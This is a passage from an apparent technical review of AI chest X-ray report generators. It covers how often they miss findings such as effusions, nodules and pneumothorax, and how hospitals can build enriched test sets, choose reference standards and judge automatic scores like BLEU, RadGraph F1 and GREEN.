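| Nodule or mass (112) | 23 (21%) | 41 (37%) | 30 (27%) | 8 (7%) | 4 (4%) | 1 (1%) |
| Pericardial effusion (59) | 0 | 0 | 3 (5%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Miliary nodules (10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax (9) | 7 (78%) | 7 (78%) | 2 (22%) | 5 (56%) | 4 (44%) | 0 |
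| Pneumoperitoneum (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pericardial effusion is fluid around the heart, miliary nodules are tiny spots scattered through both lungs, and pneumoperitoneum is free air in the abdomen, often from a perforated bowel.

These figures overstate omissions, because CT shows disease that an X-ray can't. A 66-year-old woman with fever had faint opacities in both lungs on CT, but every reader called her X-ray normal. Lim and colleagues name miliary nodules and pneumoperitoneum among the findings that X-rays often fail to show. An X-ray can also show an enlarged heart outline without showing that fluid around the heart is the cause, so the zeros in that row are unsurprising too.

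Many of the missed pleural effusions must have been visible, however. AIRead reported 51 more true effusions than the radiologists did, with only 15 more false alarms (22 against 7), which it could not have done by guessing. MAIRA-2, MedVersa and Lingshu left out most of the effusions, and a better model could have found some of those from the same images.

MedGemma's high sensitivity came with many more false alarms than AIRead's. MedGemma reported 41 more true lung opacities than the radiologists did, but it also reported opacities in 116 of the 221 patients who had none, compared with 33 for the radiologists. AIRead reported 44 more true opacities than the radiologists and had 65 false alarms. A doctor could learn little from an opacity in a MedGemma report, because MedGemma reported one for more than half of the patients without any.

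Lingshu's reports had the opposite weakness. They mentioned an opacity for 16% of the patients who had one and 11% of those who didn't, so having an opacity made little difference to whether the report mentioned one.

Every model missed most of the nodules and masses. AIRead found the most, but it still missed them in 71 of the 112 patients who had them. Some of the nodules were as small as 4 mm, which is close to the limit of what an X-ray can show.

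A buyer can learn very little from the results for rare findings because there were so few cases. With no detections in ten cases of miliary nodules, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends up to 31%, and with none in a single case of pneumoperitoneum, it extends up to 97.5%. MAIRA-2 detected five of nine pneumothoraces, which gives an interval of 21% to 86%.

### Atelectasis

Atelectasis was not one of the 15 findings. The best direct measurement of how often it is missed comes from detection software, which flags a fixed set of findings and doesn't write reports. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* found that one such product, AI-Rad Companion Chest X-ray, had a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 92% for atelectasis. Radiologists' written reports had a sensitivity of 43% and a specificity of 97%. Both missed about half of the cases, and 40%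 of the software's positive calls were wrong, compared with 24% of the radiologists'.

The software attaches a confidence score to each finding, and its sensitivity is 54% when users accept every score of 6 or more. If they accept only a score of 10, sensitivity drops to 4%. A vendor's sensitivity figure is therefore of little use to a hospital that uses a different threshold.

Human readers disagree about atelectasis so often that the original report is a poor reference standard for it. In *CheXthought* (2026), readers reinterpreted images from CheXpert Plus. They found 82.5% of the pleural effusions listed in the original reports, but only 50.1% of the atelectases and 41.9% of the consolidations. A generator that matches half of the atelectases in the original reports may therefore be doing about as well as a second human reader, but matching only half of the effusions would be well below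 that level.

The choice of reference can also change how accurate a model appears. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) scored the same classifiers on MIMIC-CXR against labels based on the images and against labels taken from the reports. It used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with the finding above a random one without it. For atelectasis, five classifiers scored 0.79 to 0.82 against image labels and 0.70 to 0.74 against the findings sections. For consolidation, the drop was larger, from about 0.79 to between 0.61 and 0.65. Part of a model's apparent error on atelectasis therefore comes from the report labels.

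*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* measures omission recovery, which is the share of omitted findings that the model reports. A finding counts as omitted if the original report left it out but a majority of five radiologists confirmed it on the image. The published results cover atelectasis, effusion and enlarged hearts, but only as improvements over a base model, so they don't provide a miss rate.

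### The lung bases and the area behind the heart

Lim and colleagues' main results don't separate the upper and lower lung. The clearest comparison of lung zones again comes from detection software, this time for pneumothorax in patients lying on their backs. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* used CT as the reference standard and found an adjusted sensitivity of 69.5% in the upper lung zones and 37.5% in the lower ones. Specificity was similar in both, so a stricter threshold for flagging pneumothorax in the lower zones would not by itself explain the gap. Sensitivity varied even more with size, from 97.4% for pneumothoraces deeper than 35 mm to 44.9% for smaller ones.

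The software missed pneumothoraces in the lower zones at about twice the rate of those in the upper zones. That ratio may not apply to atelectasis, which looks quite different, although the same overlapping heart and diaphragm can obscure both.

*A Systematic Review* summarizes a 2020 study in which software detected nodules with a sensitivity of 70%, compared with 47% for radiologists. The software did better than the radiologists at the top of the lung and around the hilum, where the main vessels and airways enter. Both struggled to find nodules behind the heart and the diaphragm. A radiologist checking a generated report may therefore miss a nodule in the same places where the model is most likely to miss one.

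*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two AI systems missed findings that a radiologist had reported. The radiologist described consolidation and a small effusion at the base of the right lung, and a vague opacity at the left base, next to the heart. The 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma described widespread opacities, mostly in the lower lungs, and wrote that there was no effusion. Harrison.Rad 1.5+, built by the company behind the technical report, reported the consolidation and the right effusion. It also reported a left effusion that the radiologist had not mentioned, and thickening in both lower zones. It never clearly reported the opacity at the left base, but a clinician still judged its report acceptable.

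### Left and right

Lim and colleagues' graders could mark a report down for naming the wrong side, but the published tables don't list these errors separately. Mall and colleagues tested laterality with 534 multiple-choice questions on X-rays of various body parts, where guessing would get 33.3% right.

| Model | Laterality questions | Diagnosis questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.2% | 77.6% |
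| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.3% | 59.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 58.2% | 75.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 50.2% | 79.3% |

MedGemma 27B chose the correct diagnosis about four times in five but the correct side only half the time, so a good diagnosis score doesn't show that a model can tell left from right. Even GPT-5.4 got the side wrong on about one question in eight.

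These percentages can't be read directly as rates of wrong-side errors in reports. A multiple-choice question indicates that there is something to locate, whereas a report generator has to detect it first. But a generator can avoid some errors by reporting only findings it can locate with confidence. Harrison.ai, which makes Harrison.Rad, also built several of the question sets.

*Your other Left!* (2025) likewise reports that vision-language models fail to identify relative positions in medical images. Some of these errors may come from the convention that the patient's right side appears on the left of the image. In *MedGround* (2026), a model checking whether descriptions matched marked regions on chest X-rays sometimes rejected correct descriptions because it confused left and right. Adding a reminder of the convention to its instructions raised the pass rate from 88.95% to 97.22%. An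 evaluation that uses a model as the judge needs the same reminder, or it may count correct sides as errors.

### The ReXrank Challenge

Results from a single emergency department can't show how a model will perform elsewhere. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) reports on the ReXrank Challenge, a public competition that ran from December 2024 to March 2025. It gives results for 24 models on 10,000 private studies from 67 US sites in the ReXGradient collection. Eight of the models were new submissions, and the team had tested the other 16 before. Each generated findings section was scored automatically against the radiologist's.

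MAIRA-2 did best on normal studies, with 91.95% of its reports free of significant error. MedVersa did best on abnormal studies, with 43.32%, so every model made a significant error in more than half of its reports on those studies. When lesser errors that would still call for some action were also counted, the share of MedVersa's reports on abnormal studies that were error-free fell to 11.70%, slightly below CXRMate-ED's 13.00%.

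A high score on normal studies is weak evidence that a model can read X-rays, because giving every patient the same normal report would also score very well. MoERad-IU nearly matched the best model on normal studies, with 90.21% of its reports free of significant error, but only 38.06% on abnormal ones. Results on abnormal studies are therefore the better starting point for comparing models.

The errors on abnormal studies include false findings and wrong descriptions as well as omissions. Some are counted unfairly against the models, because many original reports compare the image with an earlier one, and the challenge did not consistently supply earlier studies to models that could have used them. In the challenge, MAIRA-2 had a significant error in 58% of its reports on abnormal studies. Lim and colleagues' graders gave 2b or 3b to 37% of its reports in a group where about two-thirds of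 the X-rays were abnormal. The two evaluations used different patients and counted errors differently, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

Zhang and colleagues ranked the models at 30 of the sites, and the rankings varied widely. MAIRA-2 ranked first at eight sites and rarely fell below sixth. MedVersa, which ranked first overall, came first at several sites but 17th, 19th and 20th at others. CXRMate came first at three sites and 21st at another.

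These swings in rank may reflect only small differences in performance. On the error score that decided the overall ranking, the models in first and eighteenth place differed by only about 5% (0.475 against 0.451). When models are that close, small differences between groups of patients can move a model many places in the ranking. The site results are a good reason to test a model locally before buying it, but they don't establish that MedVersa fails badly at the sites where it ranked 20th.

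### Newer models

All the models in the challenge date from early 2025 or before. In February 2026, a Microsoft model called UniRG-CXR led the ReXrank leaderboard. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it beat the previous best model by more than 50% on ReXGradient and on IU X-ray. The leaderboard's main score combines several measures of similarity to the original report, so a 50% gain doesn't mean that the model misses 50% fewer findings. The researchers had also trained the model to raise most of those measures, and had included 140,000 other ReXGradient studies in its training data.

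Mall and colleagues tested a different group of newer models on ReXGradient, and whether they improved on MAIRA-2 depends on the score used. When a language model judged whether the findings matched, Harrison.Rad 1.5+ scored 73.0% and MAIRA-2 scored 65.3%. When software matched the terms without a judge, MAIRA-2 scored higher, with 46.7% against 43.1%. Harrison.ai devised both scores and considers the judged version more reliable on this dataset, because many of the reference reports have a structured format that the matching software handles poorly.

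The most useful newer figures come from Liu and colleagues' own check by four radiologists from the United States, Canada and India. They compared reports on CheXpert Plus studies with the images and counted clinically significant omissions separately from false findings. The averages per report were:

| Model | Significant omissions | Significant false findings |
|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 0.875 | 0.292 |
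| GPT-5 | 0.975 | 0.492 |
| MedVersa | 1.183 | 0.433 |
| MedGemma | 1.283 | 0.533 |

UniRG-CXR made 26% fewer significant omissions than MedVersa, a real improvement but much smaller than its lead on the leaderboard. It still left out almost one important finding per report on average, three times as many as it falsely reported.

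## Choosing test cases and a trustworthy reference

Published error rates describe other hospitals' patients, and for rare findings they are often based on ten cases or fewer. A hospital that wants to know what a report generator will miss therefore needs its own test set. The people building the test set should decide on the list of findings, the number of cases and the scoring rules before they see any generated reports, because afterwards it is tempting to excuse a miss as unimportant.

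### Listing the findings that must not be missed

Urgency is a sensible way to order the list. *RadMatch* uses four tiers adapted from American College of Radiology guidance: critical (immediately life-threatening), urgent, notable (needing follow-up or further tests) and routine. The tier of a normal finding depends on the question it answers. If a doctor orders an X-ray to check for a pneumothorax after placing a central line, a report that omits "no pneumothorax" is of little use because it doesn't answer the doctor's question.

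Each finding then needs splitting by side and lung zone. Otherwise a good overall sensitivity for pneumothorax could hide the fact that the generator misses most of those at the lung bases. A list might start like this, with local radiologists setting the tiers:

| Finding | Tier | Cases to collect separately |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Critical | Left and right; top and base of the lung; upright and lying flat |
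| Consolidation | Urgent | Left and right; upper zone, lower zone, behind the heart |
| Pleural effusion | Notable | Left and right; small and large; upright and bedside |
| Nodule or mass | Notable | Upper zone, lower zone, behind the heart or diaphragm |
| Atelectasis | Notable | Left and right base; with and without an effusion |

The last row separates atelectasis with and without an effusion because a model may rely on the effusion as a cue.

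The scoring rules also have to specify where a finding must be. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested detection software at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. They credited the software with a finding only if it marked the right place, so a nodule marked in the wrong part of the lung counted as a miss. The equivalent for a written report is naming the right finding, side and zone, with acceptable synonyms agreed beforehand.

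### How many cases are enough

If 1 in 1,000 patients has a finding, a random sample of 500 studies has a 61% chance of containing no case, and even 10,000 studies would contain only about 10. Testing for rare findings therefore means adding cases to the sample on purpose, which is called enrichment.

The rule of three gives a quick idea of how many cases to add. Suppose a generator reports all n cases of a finding. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of such a perfect result would be (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

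(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no misses in 30 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, compared with about 1% for no misses in 300.

Most generators will miss something, so it is more practical to choose a floor for sensitivity and work out how many misses the test can allow. The table gives the smallest number of cases that would show, with 95% confidence, that sensitivity is above the floor:

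| Floor for sensitivity | No misses | 1 miss | 2 misses | 5 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 | 50 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 103 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 208 |

The smallest test is rarely the best choice, because a good generator can easily fail it. A generator with a true sensitivity of 95% has only a 23% chance of completing 29 cases without a miss. If the test uses about 180 cases and allows 11 misses, the same generator has roughly an 80% chance of meeting the 90% floor.

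Published studies often have far fewer cases than that. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, compared two commercial detection products on 1,707 X-rays from a hospital in Ankara. Only 20 pneumothoraces were visible. One product found 12 of them and the other found 17, a difference of 25 percentage points that was not statistically significant. In the study by Basar and colleagues, sensitivity for pneumothorax was 90%, but with only 21 cases, the 95% confidence interval ran from 71% to 97%. The interval for effusion, with 197 cases, was narrower, from 79% to 89%.

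Several films of one patient give less information than the same number of films from different patients. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, measured how far sensitivity would differ between patient groups by chance alone. The typical difference was 1.44 times as large when they kept each patient's films together as when they treated every film as independent. Since random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a test set like theirs would need about twice as many films to compensate. Using one film per patient avoids the problem.

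Five findings on two sides and in two zones make 20 groups, and 30 cases of each would come to 600. Fewer films are needed when one film counts toward several groups. A hospital can also set a strict minimum number of cases for a few dangerous combinations, such as pneumothorax on bedside films, and pool the left and right sides for the rest.

### Finding rare cases without choosing only easy ones

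Test cases found by searching old reports for the name of a rare finding are likely to be easier than average, because the search turns up only cases that a radiologist noticed and mentioned.

*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in recognizing rare findings on X-rays. For one test set, the organizers used reports to pick 159 images that might show any of six rare findings. Two radiologists read the images independently. They agreed that a finding was present in 30 cases and disagreed on 53, and a third radiologist confirmed a finding in 49 of those 53. If the organizers had kept only the cases on which the first two agreed, they would have lost 49 of the final 79, probably including many of the hardest.

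Even so, all three competing systems scored higher on this set than on a test set from a Spanish hospital. Dong and colleagues suggest that the search and confirmation may have favored obvious examples, though the two sets also differed in image quality and mix of findings. A hospital can reduce this bias by also searching CT reports, discharge diagnoses and records of missed diagnoses for patients whose X-ray report did not mention the finding. Radiologists then need to check that the finding is visible on the X-ray.

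Enrichment doesn't distort sensitivity as long as the added cases resemble those seen in practice, but it makes positive reports look much more reliable than they will be. If π is the share of patients with the finding, the share of positive reports that are correct (the precision) is

precision = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

A system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity for a finding has a precision of 95% in a test set where half the patients have the finding, but below 2% where 1 patient in 1,000 has it. The test set therefore also needs a consecutive sample of ordinary studies to estimate how many false alarms to expect in daily use.

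### Public collections of rare and located findings

The CXR-LT competitions are named after the "long tail" of findings that each affect few patients. The 2024 round covered 45 findings on more than 377,000 X-rays, but its labels came from reports (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025, *CXR-LT 2024*). For the 2026 round, radiologists reviewed the labels of every test set, and the main test covered 30 findings on 1,400 images.

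That is still too few for the rarest findings. Average precision for hydropneumothorax, which is air and fluid together around the lung, ranged from 0.003 to 1.000 across six teams. This score rewards a system for ranking true cases near the top. If there is only one true case, the score is 1 divided by that case's rank, and all six published scores fit this pattern. The best team may have ranked that one image first and the worst team around 330th. Another test set in the same competition had no cases of infarction, one of its six findings.

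PadChest-GR (Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful public collection for testing whether reports locate findings correctly. It has 4,555 studies, with 7,037 sentences that each describe one abnormal finding. Many sentences have labels for side and zone, such as "left" and "basal" for a thin line of atelectasis. Radiologists drew boxes around 88% of the findings, and most of the rest were too diffuse to box.

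Two radiologists often drew different boxes for the same finding. The median overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the boxes covered, was 0.53. Requiring a close match to one radiologist's box would therefore fail many correct answers, so side and zone are safer criteria.

PadChest-GR is also cleaner than ordinary hospital data. Its builders left out studies with poor image quality and those where assessing a finding required a lateral view. They did not track findings with a prevalence below 1% when they sampled cases. The dataset seems to contain few bedside films, since only 5 of the 305 PadChest-GR images in one CXR-LT test set were anteroposterior views. A hospital could look for additional rare cases in the parent collection, *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and Pertusa, 2019), which has more than 160,000 images.

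*Visual Prompt Engineering for Vision Language Models in Radiology* (2024) describes three other X-ray collections in which the locations of findings are marked. VinDr-CXR has 18,000 X-rays with boxes for 22 types of finding, the NIH collection has 983 images with boxes, and JSRT has 154 images that each show a lung nodule. These collections can supplement local cases if the generator's developers did not train on them.

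### Choosing the reference standard

A generated report can be wrong only by comparison with something, and each of the three usual references hides some omissions:

| Reference | Cost | Main bias | Omissions it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | Almost nothing | The radiologist's habits, haste and knowledge of the patient | Findings the radiologist overlooked or chose not to mention |
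| Panel of radiologists | Two or more expert readings per case | Disagreement over subtle findings | Findings the whole panel overlooks |
| Same-day CT | Low if the scan exists, plus time to review it | Sicker patients, and hindsight | Any in patients who had no CT |

The original report is good enough for a first screen, because a generator that misses many findings a busy radiologist mentioned is unlikely to be safe. But it is a poor basis for the final decision, because comparing the two reports can't detect findings that both omit.

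CT, by contrast, shows many findings that the X-ray doesn't. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues confirmed 3,573 abnormalities on CT and judged that 44.6% of them, including 75% of the nodules, were not visible on the paired X-ray. They also cite a study in which the same algorithm had a sensitivity of 69.6% against CT but 82.7% against radiologists' consensus reading of the X-rays.

To count only visible findings, radiologists have to decide what is visible, and knowing the CT result affects that decision. A reader who knows where a nodule is will find traces of it on the X-ray that no one would otherwise notice. Counting these traces as missed findings makes the generator look worse than it would in ordinary use.

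Other definitions of "visible" are too narrow. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues treated linear and subsegmental atelectasis, which involves only a small part of a lung, as not visible. These made up 555 of the 581 atelectasis cases they excluded. But in PadChest-GR, a radiologist reported a thin line of atelectasis at the left lung base from the X-ray. A test that excludes all such lines can't show whether a generator misses them. Basar and colleagues used a better rule, excluding these cases only when the X-ray showed no definite trace.

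The best approach is to combine a panel with CT, in this order:

1. Two radiologists read each X-ray independently, without seeing the CT, the original report or any generated report.
2. A third radiologist settles disagreements.
3. Where a CT exists, the panel reviews it and looks at the X-ray again.
4. The panel labels each finding "seen without CT", "seen only with CT" or "not visible".

An omission is clearest when the panel saw the finding without CT. Findings the panel saw only with CT deserve a separate sensitivity figure, because a generator that reports them could help radiologists.

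The CT should be from the same day as the X-ray if possible, because fluid can build up, or a doctor can drain it, within hours. Two studies, one by Basar and colleagues and one by Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues, allowed longer gaps of up to two days for findings that change quickly, such as effusion and pneumothorax, and up to 14 days for others.

Patients who get a CT are not typical. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, 74.9% of the emergency patients had at least one of the eight target findings on CT. A test set of only such patients is a poor guide to false alarms in an outpatient clinic, so the panel should also read X-rays from patients who had no CT.

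### Keeping normal and abnormal results apart

Suppose generator A notices 30% of abnormal studies and correctly clears 98% of normal ones, while generator B notices 80% and clears 92%. Their overall accuracy depends on the mix of patients:

| Test set of 1,000 studies | A: correct | B: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 900 normal, 100 abnormal | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| 500 normal, 500 abnormal | 64.0% | 86.0% |

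On the mostly normal set, A comes out slightly ahead even though it misses 70 of the 100 abnormal studies and B misses 20.

Similarly, the two products in Ankara had equal accuracy for pleural effusion when the researchers counted each effusion separately. But one product detected the effusion in 91.3% of the patients who had a visible one, and the other in 60.5%. Their accuracy was equal because the second product's fewer false alarms offset its misses.

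The same effect explains why no model in *RadMatch* clearly beat the fixed normal report on the IU X-ray set, where the original reports averaged only 0.65 significant findings. On MIMIC-CXR, where they averaged 2.9, the best model made 2.08 significant errors per report, compared with 2.53 for the fixed report. Scoring a fixed normal report on a local test set takes almost no effort, and a generator that barely beats it on abnormal studies is not detecting much disease.

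### Keeping test images out of the training data

A model may do better on images it was trained on than on new ones, and overlap between training and test images can be easy to overlook. Lotfinia and colleagues compared their 125,992 chest X-ray test images with the published training list of RAD-DINO, a widely used image encoder, and found 114,625 of them (91%) on the list. RAD-DINO was trained on these images without labels, but its results on them are still weaker evidence of how it would perform on new patients.

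The safest choice is a set of recent local studies taken after the developer finished collecting training data. The hospital should also ask whether the developer ever received its images. Training and test data must be separated by patient, because an older film of the same person may show the same scar, pacemaker or enlarged heart. The CXR-LT organizers removed both patient and study overlaps between their own training and test sets.

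Repeated testing can also make a test set unreliable, since developers can adjust a model until it does well on those cases. In CXR-LT 2026, teams made 2,475 submissions on a development set and got immediate feedback. On the final test, each team could submit at most five times and got no feedback. A hospital can limit this kind of tuning by giving the vendor a small practice set and keeping the rest of the cases private.

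### Bedside films and patient groups

The test set should include enough bedside films to report their results separately. In the Ankara study, one product's sensitivity for effusion was 72.3% on standard frontal films and 44.7% on bedside films. The other product's sensitivity hardly changed, at 85.6% and 82.6%. An intensive care unit that used pooled results to choose between them could easily pick the wrong one.

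Results by patient group matter for a similar reason. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) defines underdiagnosis as falsely calling a patient healthy, which can leave a sick person untreated. Its classifiers made this error more often in patients who were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US public program for people with low incomes. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

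Later work makes the cause of such gaps less clear. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers at the hospitals that produced MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Within each hospital, they found no significant difference between racial groups in sensitivity or in how well the models ranked sick patients above healthy ones. But false alarm rates did differ, with a typical gap between the highest and lowest groups of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding at one hospital and 6 at the other. The groups with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, as expected if a single threshold is effectively stricter for some groups than others.

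These results suggest that adjusting the threshold may be a better first step than retraining the model, although some groups were too small to prove that sensitivity was equal. Adjusting the threshold is harder with a report generator, which usually gives the hospital only text, with no threshold to adjust.

Groups should be compared within one hospital. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all the hospitals, the typical gap in false alarms between racial groups rose to 21 per 100. All the Hispanic patients in the comparison came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients from the other, so differences between the hospitals probably caused part of that gap.

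The miss rate has to be acceptable in every patient group, even if the gap between groups is small. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which compares generated reports across patient groups, points out that a model that performs poorly for everyone can look fair.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% in one group to 80% in another, a test needs about 200 cases of the finding in each group. Few hospitals can collect that many for every finding. It is more realistic to compare the share of all abnormal studies that the generator reports as normal, because every abnormal case in the test set counts toward it.

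## Automatic scores and whether they notice a missing finding

Software can score thousands of generated reports against the reference reports in a test set far faster than radiologists could read them. But the scores in common use differ greatly in how they treat a missing finding. Some give a higher score to a report that denies the patient's only abnormality than to a correct report worded differently from the reference.

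Suppose the reference report reads: "There is left basilar atelectasis. No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." Four generators write four versions of it:

- Wrong side: the same text, with "right" in place of "left".
- Denied: the same text, with "no" in place of "left".
- Unmentioned: the same text without its first sentence.
- Reworded: "Atelectasis at the left base, otherwise normal."

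Only the reworded version is correct.

### Scores that compare wording

BLEU comes from machine translation. The usual version counts shared sequences of one to four words:

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the generated report's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. A repeated sequence counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. The brevity penalty, BP, equals 1 if the generated report is at least as long as the reference. If the generated report is shorter, BP equals exp(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the generated report and r is the number in the reference.

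The wrong-side and denied versions each keep 13 of the reference's 14 words, and both have a BLEU-4 of 0.81. Every word sequence left in the unmentioned version matches the reference, so only the brevity penalty lowers its score, to 0.57. The reworded version is the only correct report, but its BLEU-4 is zero because it shares just 3 of its 7 words ("atelectasis", "left" and "normal") and no two-word sequence with the reference.

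BERTScore replaces exact matches with similarity. A language model turns each word into a vector that reflects its context, and the software pairs each word with the most similar word in the other report:

precision = average over generated words of the highest cosine similarity to any reference word

recall = average over reference words of the highest cosine similarity to any generated word

The score is the F1 of precision and recall. It can capture the similarity in meaning between "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung", an example from the review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*. However, "left" and "right" also tend to have similar vectors because they appear in nearly identical contexts, and changing one word has little effect on an average over the whole report.

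Experiments with deliberate errors confirm the problem. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a study of spine MRI reports, found that paraphrasing lowered BERTScore by 6.6% and BLEU by 14.2%. Reversing a negation caused a 6.6% drop, and swapping an anatomical location caused a 5.3% drop. In *CTest-Metric* (2026), which tested scores on CT reports, inserted errors lowered BERTScore by only about 0.02.

A well-worded impression is also weak evidence that the findings are right. Alzughaibi (2026), in *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, scored the reports that one generator, RadVLM, wrote for 3,000 chest X-ray studies. When the BERTScore of the impression was one standard deviation higher, the RadGraph F1 of the findings was only about 0.03 higher.

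### Scores that compare findings

CheXbert F1 compares the findings listed in reports rather than their wording. CheXbert gives each of 14 observations one of four labels: present, absent, uncertain or blank. The usual next step, according to *STRIVE* (2026), is to count "present" as positive and the other three labels as negative, then compute precision, sensitivity and F1.

In the example, atelectasis is the only positive finding. The denied and unmentioned versions both miss it, so their F1 is 0, as it should be. The reworded version correctly has an F1 of 1. The wrong-side version also has an F1 of 1 because the labels don't include a side, so a generator that put every atelectasis in the wrong lung could have a perfect score.

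Whether a score reflects a missed finding also depends on which labels it covers. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* notes that some studies use all 14 observations and others only five: atelectasis, enlarged heart, consolidation, edema and effusion. Pneumothorax is not among the five, so a generator could miss every pneumothorax without lowering its score on the shorter list.

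RadGraph F1 keeps more detail. A trained extraction model turns each report into a graph, in which the nodes are entities (such as "atelectasis", marked as present, or "basilar", marked as anatomy) and the edges are relations (such as "located at"). As *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* explains, the software counts the entities that match in text and type, then the relations that match in type and in the entities they connect:

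RadGraph F1 = (F1 for entities + F1 for relations) / 2

Marked up by hand, the reference has nine entities and five relations. The wrong-side version gets one entity and one relation wrong and scores 0.84. The reworded version scores only 0.23, because "base" doesn't match "basilar" and both relations involve that word. It also replaces several normal findings with "otherwise normal". The extraction model makes mistakes too. Alzughaibi reports that its F1 on reference reports is about 0.73 to 0.82.

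RadCliQ combines four of these measures. Its developers chose the weights so that the result would predict how many errors radiologists count in a report:

RadCliQ = b₀ + b₁ × BLEU + b₂ × BERTScore + b₃ × CheXbert similarity + b₄ × RadGraph F1

CheXbert similarity compares the numerical vectors that CheXbert computes for the two reports. RadCliQ combines this similarity with other scores, and a lower value is better. It usually agrees with radiologists better than the individual scores do, but a reader can't tell from a single number whether a poor result comes from missed disease, false alarms or unusual wording.

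### Language-model judges

A language model can compare what two reports mean. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) built GREEN by having GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of reports and training a smaller model on its answers. The smaller model counts matched findings and six kinds of error: false findings, missing findings, wrong locations, wrong severity, invented comparisons with earlier studies, and omitted comparisons with earlier studies. It also classifies each error as clinically significant or insignificant.

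GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

If the judge counts normal statements as findings, each faulty version in the example has three matches and one significant error, which gives 0.75. The reworded version scores 1, provided that the judge accepts "otherwise normal" as covering the three normal statements. The hand calculations compare as follows:

| Version | BLEU-4 | CheXbert F1 (atelectasis) | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
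|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong side | 0.81 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Denied | 0.81 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unmentioned | 0.57 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Reworded (correct) | 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 1 |

GREEN is the only one of the four scores that ranks the correct report above all three faulty ones. Still, 0.75 is high for a report that omits the only abnormality, and adding correct normal statements would raise it further. A report with nine correct normal statements and a missed pneumothorax would score 0.90.

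*RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring abnormal and normal statements separately and weighting them 0.9 and 0.1. The version that doesn't mention the finding would then score 0.1. In the paper's own test, RadSEM scored a rewrite with the same meaning higher than one with the opposite meaning in 597 of 599 cases.

*FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to list the fewest line-by-line corrections that would turn the generated report into the reference. Each correction has a severity from 1 (not actionable) to 4 (emergent), and the report's score is either the sum or the highest of these. A missing finding usually appears as an inserted line. Among reports in the paper's newer set where radiologists had inserted at least one line, GPT-4 also inserted a line in 69% and Claude 3 Opus in 94%. GPT-4 sometimes put the missing content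 into a rewritten line instead, so 69% understates how often it identified missing content.

FineRadScore can also count harmless rewording as an error. When two reports differed only in wording, GPT-4 made an average of 0.75 corrections per report and Claude 3 Opus made 3.5, mostly of the lowest severity. Adding up the severities would therefore penalize a generator for its style much more than using only the highest one would.

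The usual test of these scores is ReXVal, a set of 200 report pairs in which six radiologists counted the errors. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical order to 0 for no relationship. Ostmeier and colleagues compared the scores with the radiologists' counts and found a tau of 0.35 for BLEU, 0.63 for GREEN and 0.79 for the plain number of errors that the GREEN model counted. Agreement between radiologists was 0.81. The plain count has an advantage because it is compared with another count, but it is easier to interpret than the GREEN ratio.

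GREEN was weakest at counting location errors, such as naming the wrong side. Its counts differed from the radiologists' average by 0.21 per report, compared with 0.13 to 0.16 for individual radiologists.

### How the scores compare with radiologists who saw the images

In ReXVal, radiologists compared generated reports with reference reports, so they could not credit a finding that the reference had left out. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) had radiologists judge reports against the images instead.

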